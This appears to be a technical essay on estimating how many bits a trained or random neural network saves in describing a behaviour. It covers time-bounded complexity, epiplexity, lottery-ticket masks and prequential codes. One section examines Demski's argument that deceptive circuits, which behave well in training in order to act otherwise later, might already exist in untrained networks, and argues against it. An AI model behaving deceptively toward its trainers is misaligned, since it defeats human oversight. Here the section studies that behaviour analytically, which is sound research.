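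Behaviours chosen at random are an exception. If someone labels each of 10,000 photographs at random from ten possibilities, the list of labels takes about 33,219 bits to write out. By the counting argument for short programs, the chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter than this can produce the list is less than one in a million. If a 500-bit program can reproduce the whole list using a network trained on these labels, the network almost certainly saves at least 32,699 bits. Researchers could plant such behaviours in networks to check whether a method of estimating savings gives the right answer.

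For ordinary tasks, the best reply is to treat the from-scratch length as a conjecture. Many people have tried to write short programs that translate between languages, and none of these programs comes close to a large language model. This is good evidence that C(T at δ) is large at high scores, although a short program that translates well would refute the conjecture. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose tasks that plausibly have high complexity and measure only the length with the model, so they don't report how much information their models contain about any task.

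A description length correctly measures only the final program, not the search that produced it, so a short program may have taken a great deal of data and computation to find. The shortest program for a behaviour may also take a very long time to run.

### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity places no limit on running time, so it can make a trained network look almost useless. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that a short program can implement the training algorithm, while the trained network has tens of millions of weights. At 16 bits each, 30 million weights would take up 480 million bits.

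Suppose that the self-play program, including the rules and a random seed, has 100,000 bits. Running it produces the trained player, so both K(θ) and the description length of the player's behaviour are at most about 100,000 bits. Having the network can therefore shorten the description of the behaviour by at most about 100,000 bits, even though the network itself has 480 million. The same problem arises for perfect play. A short program can consider every possible continuation of the game and choose the best move (the minimax strategy), but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board.

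Allowing unlimited running time can also make a behaviour look more present than it is. Two random 1,000-bit primes take nearly 2,000 bits to describe from scratch. Given their product, a short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, so the product saves nearly all of those bits. But no known method would factor the product in a practical amount of time. Similarly, someone could store an encrypted copy of a behaviour in a network's weights. If a short program could try every key and recognise the correct decryption, the test would count the behaviour as present, even for a user who has no realistic way to recover it.

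The result for AlphaZero is defensible as a measure of how much information came from outside, which is very little, since everything in the trained player follows from the rules and the algorithm. But a person who has to choose a move in the next minute would much rather have the trained network than the 100,000-bit program, because the network supplies the result of thousands of hours of computation. A count of bits with no time limit leaves this out.

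#### Two ways to charge for time

The most direct fix is a time limit. Time-bounded complexity, often written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. For a task, we can require the program to answer each input within t steps. If a chess program has a minute per move and must start afresh for each one, it can't train itself by self-play or examine every continuation. It has to contain the weights or some other compact source of chess skill. The from-scratch length may then be millions of bits, while a program with access to the network still needs only a short command to run it.

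A time limit also raises the upper limit on the saving. The derivation still joins two programs, but the joined program has to print θ and use it before time runs out. If the time limit is too short for training, the part that prints θ has to store most of the weights directly, which makes the relevant description of the network much longer than 100,000 bits.

The size of the saving depends on t. If the rules allow months of preparation before the first move, self-play fits within the limit and the saving shrinks again. The saving also depends on δ. Compact hand-written chess programs can play well under a one-minute limit, so the network would save little at modest playing strengths. I think the most useful time limit is usually close to the time needed to run the network, because the saving then measures what someone gains by having the network instead of a blank machine of the same speed.

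With a fixed time limit of t steps, the shortest program is computable in principle, because we can run every program up to a given length for that long and see which succeed. This isn't practical, because there are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits.

Leonid Levin's measure Kt avoids choosing a limit by putting a price on time. It is the smallest value, over all programs that print x, of

program length + log₂(number of steps).

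Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to the total. This is a natural penalty for blind search, because trying 2ⁿ possibilities takes at least 2ⁿ steps and so adds at least n bits, as many as it takes to specify the right one. A program therefore can't reduce its total by guessing a long key instead of storing it.

But Kt adds only a small penalty for AlphaZero's training time. If training takes 10²² steps, Kt adds 73 bits to the 100,000-bit self-play program, and even 10¹²⁰ steps would add only 399. Kt therefore offsets the bits a program saves by replacing a long address with an equally long search, but only a strict time limit excludes programs that replace millions of stored bits with a long but feasible computation.

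Language models could in theory have the same problem as chess players. Finzi and colleagues suggest that much simpler programs might model natural data, for example by simulating the basic laws of physics, but that this would probably take more computation than any physically realisable observer could perform. We therefore can't rule out that the from-scratch length of an ordinary language task is surprisingly small unless we set a realistic time limit, which excludes programs that need that much computation.

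#### Epiplexity

Time-bounded complexity is still low for some data that no observer with limited time could predict. The output of a good pseudorandom generator, for example, has a short, fast program consisting of the generator and its seed. Someone who sees only the output can't distinguish it from coin flips in any reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, to measure the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

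They consider programs that assign probabilities to possible data and run within a time limit T. For random data X, the best program P is the one that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data using the program's probabilities. Epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of the best program and measures the patterns the observer can use. Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the second term for that program and measures what still looks random to the observer.

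Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every sequence, and longer programs do no better. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly the same is true of pseudorandom output for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. For that observer, almost every bit counts as random, and the epiplexity stays close to a constant.

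They also trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that update by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. All the rules have equally short descriptions, but the results were very different. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the outcome, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, the error kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure.

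Another experiment with rule 54 is a small-scale version of the problem with AlphaZero. Some models had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With limited computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose with more computation as they learned increasingly complicated patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly became better, and both epiplexity and total description length dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step. An observer without enough time to run this short program needed a longer one.

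Epiplexity has a conditional version, in which the program can also read a fixed string such as a model's weights. This lets us define a time-limited saving for data as the minimum total description length within time T without the weights, minus the same quantity with them. Finzi and colleagues define the conditional quantities and suggest using them to find which additional data would most help a pretrained model, but leave this for future work. Estimating epiplexity requires training networks, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the two standard coding methods naturally gives a low-compute estimate from each batch of data.

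When time is limited, the saving is no longer symmetric in general, because computing in one direction can be much easier than in the other. For example, knowing two primes helps greatly in describing their product, but knowing the product may not help much in finding the primes within a practical time limit. Similarly, a network may make a behaviour easy to produce even if an observer with the same time limit could learn almost nothing about the weights from that behaviour.

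What the observer is given in advance matters as much with a time limit as without one. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a risk model that learns from simulated crises. The simulated data can contain a lot of structure for a learner that has to discover the simulator's rules, but the epiplexity can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. This happens only if the learner can use the code within the time limit. For example, the code for self-play wouldn't help a chess player choose a move in the next minute.

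Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, regardless of its use, so a high total doesn't establish that any particular behaviour is present. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate after further training on chess puzzles, but the board-first models were significantly more accurate after further training on judging which side was ahead.

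## Random networks: what it costs to pick a behaviour out of untrained weights

An untrained network's weights have not been fitted to any data, so the description-length test should find almost no behaviour in them. But researchers have made untrained networks recognise images just by deleting weights, and have proved that deleting the right weights turns a large enough random network into a close copy of any smaller one. Whether the behaviour was already there depends on how many bits it takes to specify which weights to delete.

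### Masks over random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that a mask, which determines which weights to keep, can make an untrained network more accurate. An untrained network labels about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is no better than guessing. They trained a network, recorded which weights ended up large, reset every weight to its original random value, and deleted the weights that had not ended up large. The resulting network labelled nearly 40% of digits correctly with no further training. Accuracy reached 80% when they kept only the large weights that had the same sign before and after training. The same kind of mask reached 24% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

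They then trained the mask. Every weight stayed at its random value, and gradient descent adjusted the probability of keeping it. These masks reached up to 95.3% on the digits and 65.4% on the photographs. The best figures rose to 98.0% and 76.5% when they also scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones and gave all the weights in a layer the same size, keeping their random signs. Networks with trained weights scored 97.7% and 78.3%.

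Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled the idea up. In their method, every weight has a score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores, including those of unused weights, so a weight that was dropped can be used again. They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million random weights. Keeping 30% of the weights gave 73.3% accuracy, which matches ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights. Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when its weights are trained.

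Training can also pick a behaviour out of random weights without deleting connections. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection has K fixed random values, and training selects one of them. A small digit classifier reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

In all of these experiments, only the weights were untrained. Gradient descent still made many passes through labelled images, and its results went into the mask or the menu choices. Zhou and colleagues note that their first masks were the only route by which information from training reached the original network, and that a mask and a random seed are enough to rebuild the whole network.

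### Building a weight out of random numbers

Ramanujan and colleagues give a quick argument that a good mask should exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork has weights close enough to those of some trained network. With S subnetworks, the chance that none is close enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. But a match becomes likely only when S is around 1/q, and picking out one of that many subnetworks takes about log₂(1/q) bits. For the same reason, it takes many bits to specify where a given long string appears in the digits of π.

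Malach, Yehudai and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). To copy one weight of a target network, they search many random weights for one that is close enough and delete the rest. If the weight lies between −1 and 1 and the copy must be within 0.01 of it, about one random draw in 100 will do, so roughly 460 draws give a 99% chance of finding one. The full construction must match pairs of weights, and the random network's width grows polynomially with the target network's size and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

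Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, needed far fewer random weights because they added several together. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random network offers these five weights in its place:

0.62, −0.35, 0.48, −0.81, 0.17

None of the five numbers is close to the target weight of 0.30, but the first, third and fourth add up to 0.29. The mask 10110, which keeps those three, therefore matches the target to within 0.01. The mask 00111 would give a weight of −0.16 from the same five numbers.

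Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count, so the gaps between neighbouring sums tend to shrink exponentially. The proof relies on a 1998 theorem by George Lueker: if n numbers are drawn at random between −1 and 1, and n is at least a constant times log(1/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε, every target between −1/2 and 1/2 is within ε of the sum of some subset.

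The neurons in these proofs apply ReLU, which outputs a neuron's total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A copied weight w must multiply negative inputs correctly too, so the construction uses the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx) and has separate groups of random weights for positive and negative inputs. This requires an extra layer of neurons for each layer of the target, which makes the random network twice as deep as the target. It is also wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's size and with 1/ε. With high probability, one such network can be pruned into a close copy of every target network of the given shape.

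*Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) proves a similar result in a way that makes the mask's role easier to see. The random weights are drawn from a distribution with many values near zero, so that some come out close to 1/2, some to 1/4, some to 1/8, and so on. The mask can then be the target weight written in binary. For example, 0.6875 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.1011 in binary, so its mask is 1011. The actual proof uses powers of 2/3 instead of 1/2, to allow for random weights that aren't exactly equal to the intended values.

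Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, later extended the proofs to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Attention multiplies two weight matrices together, so they use two random matrices to copy the product of the target's two, with no extra layer. They also extend the result to whole transformers (the usual design for language models) without normalisation layers. In a small test, the copying error fell as 0.8·e^(−0.06n), where n is the width of the random attention layer, so halving the error took about 12 more units of width. They also trained masks over random versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that enlarging two groups of the random weights by the factor derived from their theory brought the masked networks' performance closer to that of trained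 ones.

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, consider weights limited to a grid of values, as in real computers. In this setting, a mask can copy the target network exactly. They stress that the target is used only in the proof. Nobody has it in practice, and identifying it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

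### Counting the bits in the mask

Specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 means picking one of 100 intervals of width 0.02, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If only the mask distinguishes one target weight from another, it must contain at least 6.6 bits per weight, so copying a million arbitrary weights takes at least 6.6 million bits of mask. The minimum is the same for Malach's method, which picks a single random weight, and Pensia's, which adds several, because it depends only on the number of possible targets the mask must distinguish.

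Pensia and colleagues use this kind of counting to prove that their construction is close to the best possible. A network with N weights has at most 2^N masks. Producing a close copy of every linear function with d inputs and d outputs (up to a size limit) requires at least as many masks as there are distinguishable functions, so N must be at least proportional to d² log(1/ε). The result holds for any distribution of the random weights. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) also describes the logarithmic dependence on ε as optimal.

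They also tried the method on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights, using about 21 random numbers for each weight and a tolerance of 0.01. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the copy kept the original's accuracy of 97.19%. Writing out the original weights to this precision takes 6.6 bits each, or 2.6 million bits in total. A mask over 21 random numbers per weight has about 8.3 million entries, so the copy has a longer description than the original.

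Naming one subset of 21 numbers takes 21 bits, but most of those bits are unnecessary because many subsets work. If the numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, roughly 9,000 of the 2.1 million subsets have sums within 0.01 of a typical target weight. A sender could check the subsets in a fixed order and send the position of the first one that works, which takes about 8 bits. No scheme can average fewer than 6.6 bits for arbitrary weights.

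Guaranteeing the whole network's behaviour can require much more precision per weight, because errors build up from layer to layer. Orseau and colleagues derive the precision needed when each layer can't amplify its input. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons and a final error of 0.01, each weight has to be accurate to about one part in 86 million, or 26 bits. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the digit classifier worked with far less precision.

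These figures assume that the target network's weights are arbitrary. If the target has a short description, so does its mask, because a program can reconstruct the target from that description and then find the subsets of the random weights that match it. The mask might have millions of entries and still take only a few thousand bits to specify. But describing the target without the random network would take about as many bits.

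The masks that researchers found by training are also large enough to hold all the information in the training labels. The digit classifier of Zhou and colleagues has 266,000 weights, so its mask can hold up to 266,000 bits. Listing the correct labels for its 55,000 training images takes about 183,000 bits. For the ImageNet result, specifying which 30% of the 69 million weights to pick takes about 61 million bits, nearly five times what it takes to list the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. The masks also work on new images, so they don't just store labels.

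Accuracy also tends to be highest where the mask can carry the most information. Ramanujan and colleagues found that masks did best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible subnetworks is greatest near 50%. When they widened the network but kept the number of surviving weights fixed, accuracy rose. Specifying which one million weights to keep takes 2 million bits if the network has two million weights, and about 3.2 million bits if it has four million. This evidence is only suggestive, because a network with very few surviving weights would do badly anyway, and one with almost none removed is still nearly random.

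Everything specific to a behaviour enters when someone computes the mask, even though the mask is useless without the particular weights it was made for. Suppose a behaviour is written as a million bits, and another million random bits stand for the weights. The mask has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so recovering the behaviour takes both the mask and the random bits. But the random bits existed before anyone chose the behaviour, and a different set would have worked just as well with a different mask of the same length.

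### A limit for all random weights

So far, the counting has concerned masks. A more general argument covers every way of using a random network, including prompts, further training and any other program that reads the weights. Let b be a behaviour fixed in advance, and let θ be weights drawn at random from a distribution that a program can compute. Then

the average over θ of 2^(K(b) − K(b|θ)) ≤ c,

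where c depends on the distribution but not on b. The proof turns the random networks themselves into a code for b that needs no network.

For any θ, the values of 2^(−K(b|θ)) for all behaviours b add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality. Let q(b) be the average of 2^(−K(b|θ)) over all possible draws of θ. These averages also add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and they don't depend on any one network.

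Anything that assigns probabilities can serve as a code, so b has a description of about −log₂ q(b) bits, plus a fixed program of some length a that works out q. That program can only approach q from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer on more and more possible networks. A standard result called the coding theorem shows that this is enough. Therefore

K(b) ≤ −log₂ q(b) + a,

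which is the same as 2^K(b) × q(b) ≤ 2^a. Since K(b) doesn't depend on θ, the left-hand side is exactly the average of 2^(K(b) − K(b|θ)), and c is 2^a.

Large savings must therefore be rare. If a saving of at least k bits had probability p, it would contribute at least p × 2^k to the average, so p can't exceed c × 2^(−k). Suppose describing the network's layout and its distribution of starting weights takes 2,000 bits, so a is about 2,000. The chance that a random network saves 2,020 bits or more on a given behaviour is then less than one in a million, however many weights the network has.

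If the weights come from a pseudorandom generator, knowing them can shorten the description of any behaviour by at most about the number of bits needed to specify the seed, the generator's code and the layout. This limit doesn't involve probability. With a 64-bit seed and 3,000 bits for the code and layout, it is about 3,064 bits.

The condition that b is fixed in advance matters when the weights are truly random. The bound doesn't cover a list of the network's own outputs, because someone has to look at the weights before choosing that behaviour.

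#### When many behaviours will do

A task specified by a score accepts many different functions, and a random network might happen to shorten the description of one of them. The bound for a single b doesn't directly rule this out, and for some artificial tasks a random network does save an enormous number of bits. One such task is to print any million-bit string that has no description shorter than 999,980 bits. Nearly all million-bit strings qualify, so a network whose weights hold a million truly random bits almost certainly contains one, and a very short program can print it. Without the network, the program must by definition be at least 999,980 bits long.

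A result in *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) limits how common such cases are. The paper's main lemma implies that if a randomly chosen program has a reasonable chance of printing some member of a set, then at least one member has a correspondingly short description, unless the set is what they call exotic. Exotic sets, such as the set of strings without short descriptions, carry a lot of information about which programs eventually halt, and no program can work that out in general. For other sets, if random weights often make a task easy, then some short program does too.

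Suppose one random network in ten reaches 90% on an ordinary task with the help of a 200-bit program. A sender without a network can try seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on until the generated network works, then send that seed along with the 200-bit program. The seed will typically take only a few bits, and the receiver can use it to recreate the network, given the generator's code and the layout. This assumes that the generator's output is as good as true randomness for the task, which is safe to assume for recognising digits.

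### Deceptive circuits before training

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, raised a more worrying possibility in 2021. He argued that deceptive circuits may be present in a network before training. A deceptive circuit is a part of a network that behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can do something else later. The argument has four steps:

1. A large random network has an astronomical number of subnetworks.
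2. Some of these already perform well on the training task, and training works largely by strengthening them and weakening the rest.
3. A deceptive subnetwork would also perform well during training, so training could strengthen it too.
4. Deception therefore wouldn't have to develop during training, and watching for its development might not prevent it.

The first step is true. The existence proofs also support the first half of the second step for large enough networks, if we judge a subnetwork by how it performs after the rest of the network is deleted. Under the same condition, they imply that a deceptive subnetwork exists if any network of the right size is deceptive. But they also imply that there are honest subnetworks, and subnetworks that fail at the task in every possible way, so the existence of a deceptive one is no evidence about what will happen.

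John Wentworth points out that deletion changes what the remaining neurons compute, which is a problem for the second half of that step. Until someone deletes the other weights, the supposed circuit does nothing deceptive or useful, so training has no good performance to strengthen.

Another counterexample from this debate is the network of parallel connections, whose mask directly encodes the finished network's weights. Orseau and colleagues build nearly the same thing out of random weights in their proof, so the example is less contrived than it may look. Anyone who accepts the existence proofs as evidence of deceptive circuits should accept the parallel connections too.

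The more subgraphs a random network has, the more likely it is that some are deceptive, but the more bits it can take to specify one of them. A network with a billion weights has 2^1,000,000,000 masks, so specifying a subgraph can take up to a billion bits. If a deceptive planner takes ten million bits to describe from scratch, the bound implies that describing it given a random network almost certainly still takes nearly ten million.

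A better version of this reply would consider what fraction of the well-performing subnetworks are deceptive. If training did pick at random among the subnetworks that perform well, and one in 1,000 of those were deceptive, a trainer who ran the process many times should worry, however long the addresses were. The existence proofs show only that the fraction isn't zero.

Another reply is that a circuit doesn't have to be a separate set of neurons. Perhaps no single neuron responds to dogs, but some linear combination does, meaning a sum of neuron outputs, each with its own multiplier. Training can then increase that combination while every neuron goes on computing what it did before, which answers Wentworth's point about deletion. But the information that picks out the behaviour now has to be in the multipliers. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues prove that choosing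 such multipliers is about as powerful as deleting whole neurons. They also cite a result that random neurons combined this way can't even approximate one new ReLU neuron unless the number of neurons or the size of the multipliers grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some combination of random neurons may correlate slightly with dogs, but a combination that amounts to a deceptive planner is far less likely to be feasible.

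The most careful reply replaces subnetworks with the tangent space. If training changes each weight only slightly, the network's output on an input x is approximately

f(x, θ₀) + Δ₁g₁(x) + Δ₂g₂(x) + … + Δ_N g_N(x),

where θ₀ stands for the initial weights, Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and gᵢ(x) is how fast the output changes with that weight at the start. The functions g₁ to g_N are fixed as soon as the network is initialised. All the functions that this formula can produce make up the tangent space, and training finds one of them that fits the data. In this picture, the "tickets" are points in the tangent space. The picture is also closer to what gradient descent does, at least in very wide networks, where the weights hardly move.

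The tangent space is still so large that membership in it means little. If a network with 266,000 weights has to sort 10,000 photographs into dogs and non-dogs, fitting the labels means solving 10,000 equations with 266,000 unknowns. In general, there is a solution for each of the 2^10,000 possible sets of labels. Picking the right one takes up to 10,000 bits, which the training labels provide. The space may well contain both a deceptive function and its honest counterpart.

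I don't think Demski's argument shows that deception is already present in random weights. By the description-length test, they no more contain deception than they contain chess or Portuguese. This doesn't rule out training producing a deceptive network, because that depends on what training adds.

### Short descriptions and what training can reach

A behaviour with a long description can still be trained into a network, because training data can supply a great many bits and gradient descent is good at absorbing them. Gradient descent found the ImageNet mask, which takes up to 61 million bits to specify. *Slot Machines* cites work in which networks memorised randomly generated labels, which have no short description.

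Training may never find a behaviour even if its description is very short. Suppose a behaviour appears only when 100 particular entries in a mask are all correct, and getting 99 right is no better than getting none. Specifying the entries takes only 100 bits, but gradient descent follows small improvements, and here there are none until the last entry is in place. Blind search would take about 2^100 attempts. Even with better guidance, finding the best mask can be infeasible. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every set of data.

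Whether training will produce a behaviour therefore depends on whether there is a path of steady improvement towards it, and on which behaviours training tends to favour among those that fit the data. Part of that preference exists before training and comes from the architecture: the network's layout, the functions its neurons compute and the distribution of its starting weights.

### What the architecture contributes

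A network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. For example, a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might output yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + v is above zero and no otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and v are uniform between −1 and 1, the neuron outputs yes for all four input pairs with probability 13/48, or about 27%, and no for all four with the same probability. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four pairs, so each function would have probability 6.25% if all were equally likely. The function that outputs yes only when exactly one input is 1 has probability zero, because no setting of the weights produces it.

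This preference shortens some descriptions. Specifying "always yes" takes 4 bits if all 16 functions are treated as equally likely, but about 1.9 bits with a code based on the neuron's probabilities. The shorter code uses only the rule for drawing the weights, so it doesn't require drawing any.

Larger networks have a similar bias. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that common designs with random weights strongly favour simple functions, meaning those whose output changes slowly as the input changes. This bias depends on components such as ReLU. Some other activation functions favour more complicated behaviour, especially when the weights are large.

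An architecture can even favour functions suited to a particular kind of data. Orseau and colleagues describe work by Ulyanov and colleagues on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Untrained networks of this kind already capture much of what is needed to remove noise from photographs or fill in missing patches. This information seems to come entirely from the network's structure. Gaier and Ha searched for layouts that work when every connection has the same weight. Ramanujan and colleagues recount that these networks reached about 92% accuracy on handwritten digits, whatever the shared value was. Since the weights amount to a single number that hardly matters, the ability must come from the search for the layout.

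The description-length test can separate the architecture's contribution from that of the random weights if the decoder receives a description of the architecture, A, before the weights, θ. The architecture saves K(b) − K(b|A) bits, and the weights save a further K(b|A) − K(b|A, θ). The architecture's saving can be no larger than the length of its own description, typically a few thousand bits, though those bits may be useful because they reflect years of experiments on which designs learn well. The proof of the bound still works when the decoder has A from the start, and the constant no longer has to include the length of the architecture's description. For any behaviour fixed in advance, the weights almost certainly add no more than a few dozen bits beyond a small constant that depends on the reference machine.

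Redrawing a random network's weights with a new seed is a practical way to check whether the original weights were especially suited to a task. If the new network learns the task about as easily, or needs a mask of about the same length, they were not. The same check gives a very different result for a trained network, because redrawing its weights destroys whatever training put there.

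## Minimum description length: measuring the saving from labelled examples

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for a behaviour, but it is easy to compute how many bits a particular method needs to send a set of correct answers. Some of these methods use a neural network that learns as the answers arrive. Such a method can be run once starting from a random network and once from a trained one, and the difference in length estimates how many bits the trained network saves.

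The methods come from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats learning as compression, so the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together.

### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 1,000 questions, but only the sender has the correct yes-or-no answers, called labels. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model M and then uses its predictions to describe the labels D. The total length is

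L(M) + L(D|M).

A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Machine-learning researchers call this the cross-entropy loss, and they usually train models by reducing it, so an ordinary training log is also a record of code lengths.

A more complicated model is worth sending only if it shortens the encoded labels by more than it adds to the length of the model. A 50-bit rule that gets 95% of the answers right needs about another 286 bits to send 1,000 labels exactly. The total of 336 bits is shorter than a perfect rule that takes 400. With 2,000 labels, the perfect rule is better, because it still takes 400 bits while the imperfect one needs a total of about 623.

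For a neural network, L(M) can be very large. At 16 bits per weight, the small digit classifier in the lottery ticket experiments takes 4.3 million bits to write out, while its training labels take about 183,000. One remedy is the variational code, which transmits each weight only as precisely as the predictions require, so weights whose exact values hardly matter take very few bits.

### The prequential code

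The prequential code avoids sending weights at all. Its name is short for "predictive sequential", and it works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a network. They agree on a training procedure, including any random seeds, and on the order of the questions.
2. The network predicts the first label, and the sender encodes the true label using that prediction.
3. The receiver makes the same prediction with the other copy and uses it to decode the label.
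4. Both train their copies on the label in the same way, so the copies remain identical, and then go on to the next question.

By the end, the receiver has all the labels and an exact copy of the trained network. The code length is the sum of the network's losses on each label, measured just before it trains on that label. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) explains that if the learning procedure compresses well, this total is close to the joint Kolmogorov complexity of the data and the trained network, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

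This scheme doesn't count the bits needed to send the questions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice when the aim is to learn how answers depend on inputs. But if someone chooses the questions, or their order, after seeing the answers, that choice can convey information about the labels that isn't counted. For example, if the sender puts all the "yes" questions first, the receiver can fill in all 1,000 labels from the number of "yes" answers, which takes about 10 bits to send. Similarly, specifying the ten most instructive questions out of a million takes about 178 bits, far more than the ten bits in their yes-or-no labels. The questions and their order must therefore be random or fixed in advance, or the total must include the bits needed to specify the choice.

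Even a random order affects the result, because an early example may happen to be especially helpful. For independently drawn examples, the expected length is the same for every order, so averaging over several shuffles reduces this variation.

### The same labels from two starting points

Suppose the network starts with random weights. It learns nothing useful from the first 200 labels, which take 1 bit each. The next 300 take 0.5 bits each and the last 500 take 0.2 bits each. The total is 200 + 150 + 100 = 450 bits.

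Suppose the sender and receiver start with a pretrained network instead. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each and the other 990 take 0.1 bits each, so the total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits. The pretrained network saves 341 bits on these labels.

Part of each total is unrelated to learning. If the first network ends with a loss of 0.2 bits per label on new questions, encoding 1,000 new labels would still take 200 bits after training. Subtracting these from its total leaves an excess description length of 250 bits. If the pretrained network ends with a loss of 0.1 bits per label, subtracting 100 bits leaves an excess of 9 bits. The two excess lengths differ by 241 bits, and the other 100 bits of the saving come from the pretrained network's better final predictions.

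The network can't save much more than 1,000 bits on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, because without it the sender could send each label as a single bit. If a task takes ten million bits to specify from scratch, this test misses almost all of them. It measures how much the network saves on this set of labels, which may be far less than it saves on specifying the whole behaviour.

### Measurements on real networks

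Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used the prequential code to show that deep networks compress their training labels well. For a standard set of handwritten digits, their best code for the labels took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length needed without any learning, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of test digits correctly.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the idea to testing whether a language model represents a property, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers often test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. High accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the probe may have learned the property during its own training.

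They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with about 950,000 words labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they used Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can help a probe identify the word, but it contains no information about which random tag goes with it. In the prequential code, they sent the first 0.1% of the labels without using a model. They then trained the probe on everything sent so far, and retrained it each time the amount of data roughly doubled.

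At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took much more information to learn, with a code length of 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real tags. One layer up, where the activations also reflect context, the code length was 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. A variational code gave similar results and removed neurons the probe didn't need. At the lowest layer, the probe's two inner layers kept 33 and 49 neurons for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

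Voita and Titov also ran an experiment similar to the two-start comparison. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones and measured how many bits a new probe needed for each of several tasks. The table gives prequential code lengths for the first layer above the lowest.

| Task | Labels | Bits with random layers | Bits with trained layers | Saving | Saving per label |
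| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 2,070,382 | 294,000 | 192,000 | 102,000 | 0.05 |
| Type of phrase | 1,851,590 | 1,081,000 | 570,000 | 511,000 | 0.28 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 207,830 | 65,000 | 51,000 | 14,000 | 0.07 |
| Relation between two nouns | 6,851 | 11,800 | 8,800 | 3,000 | 0.44 |

The trained layers save many bits on every task. These savings come only from training the layers above the lowest, because both versions kept ELMo's trained word representations.

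The random layers also seem to save a lot, since the part-of-speech labels took 462,000 bits with only the lowest layer, 168,000 more than with the random layers. This is consistent with the limit on what random weights can save, because the probes received different inputs. A probe on the lowest layer receives only the word it has to label, while the random layers mix in information about the surrounding words. That information comes from the sentence, so another set of random weights would probably do about as well.

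### How many labels to use

The relation task has so few labels that its total saving is the smallest in the table, even though its saving per label is the largest. The ranking of tasks by total saving can therefore depend on how much data someone collected for each one. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that dataset size can even reverse a comparison between two representations of the same data.

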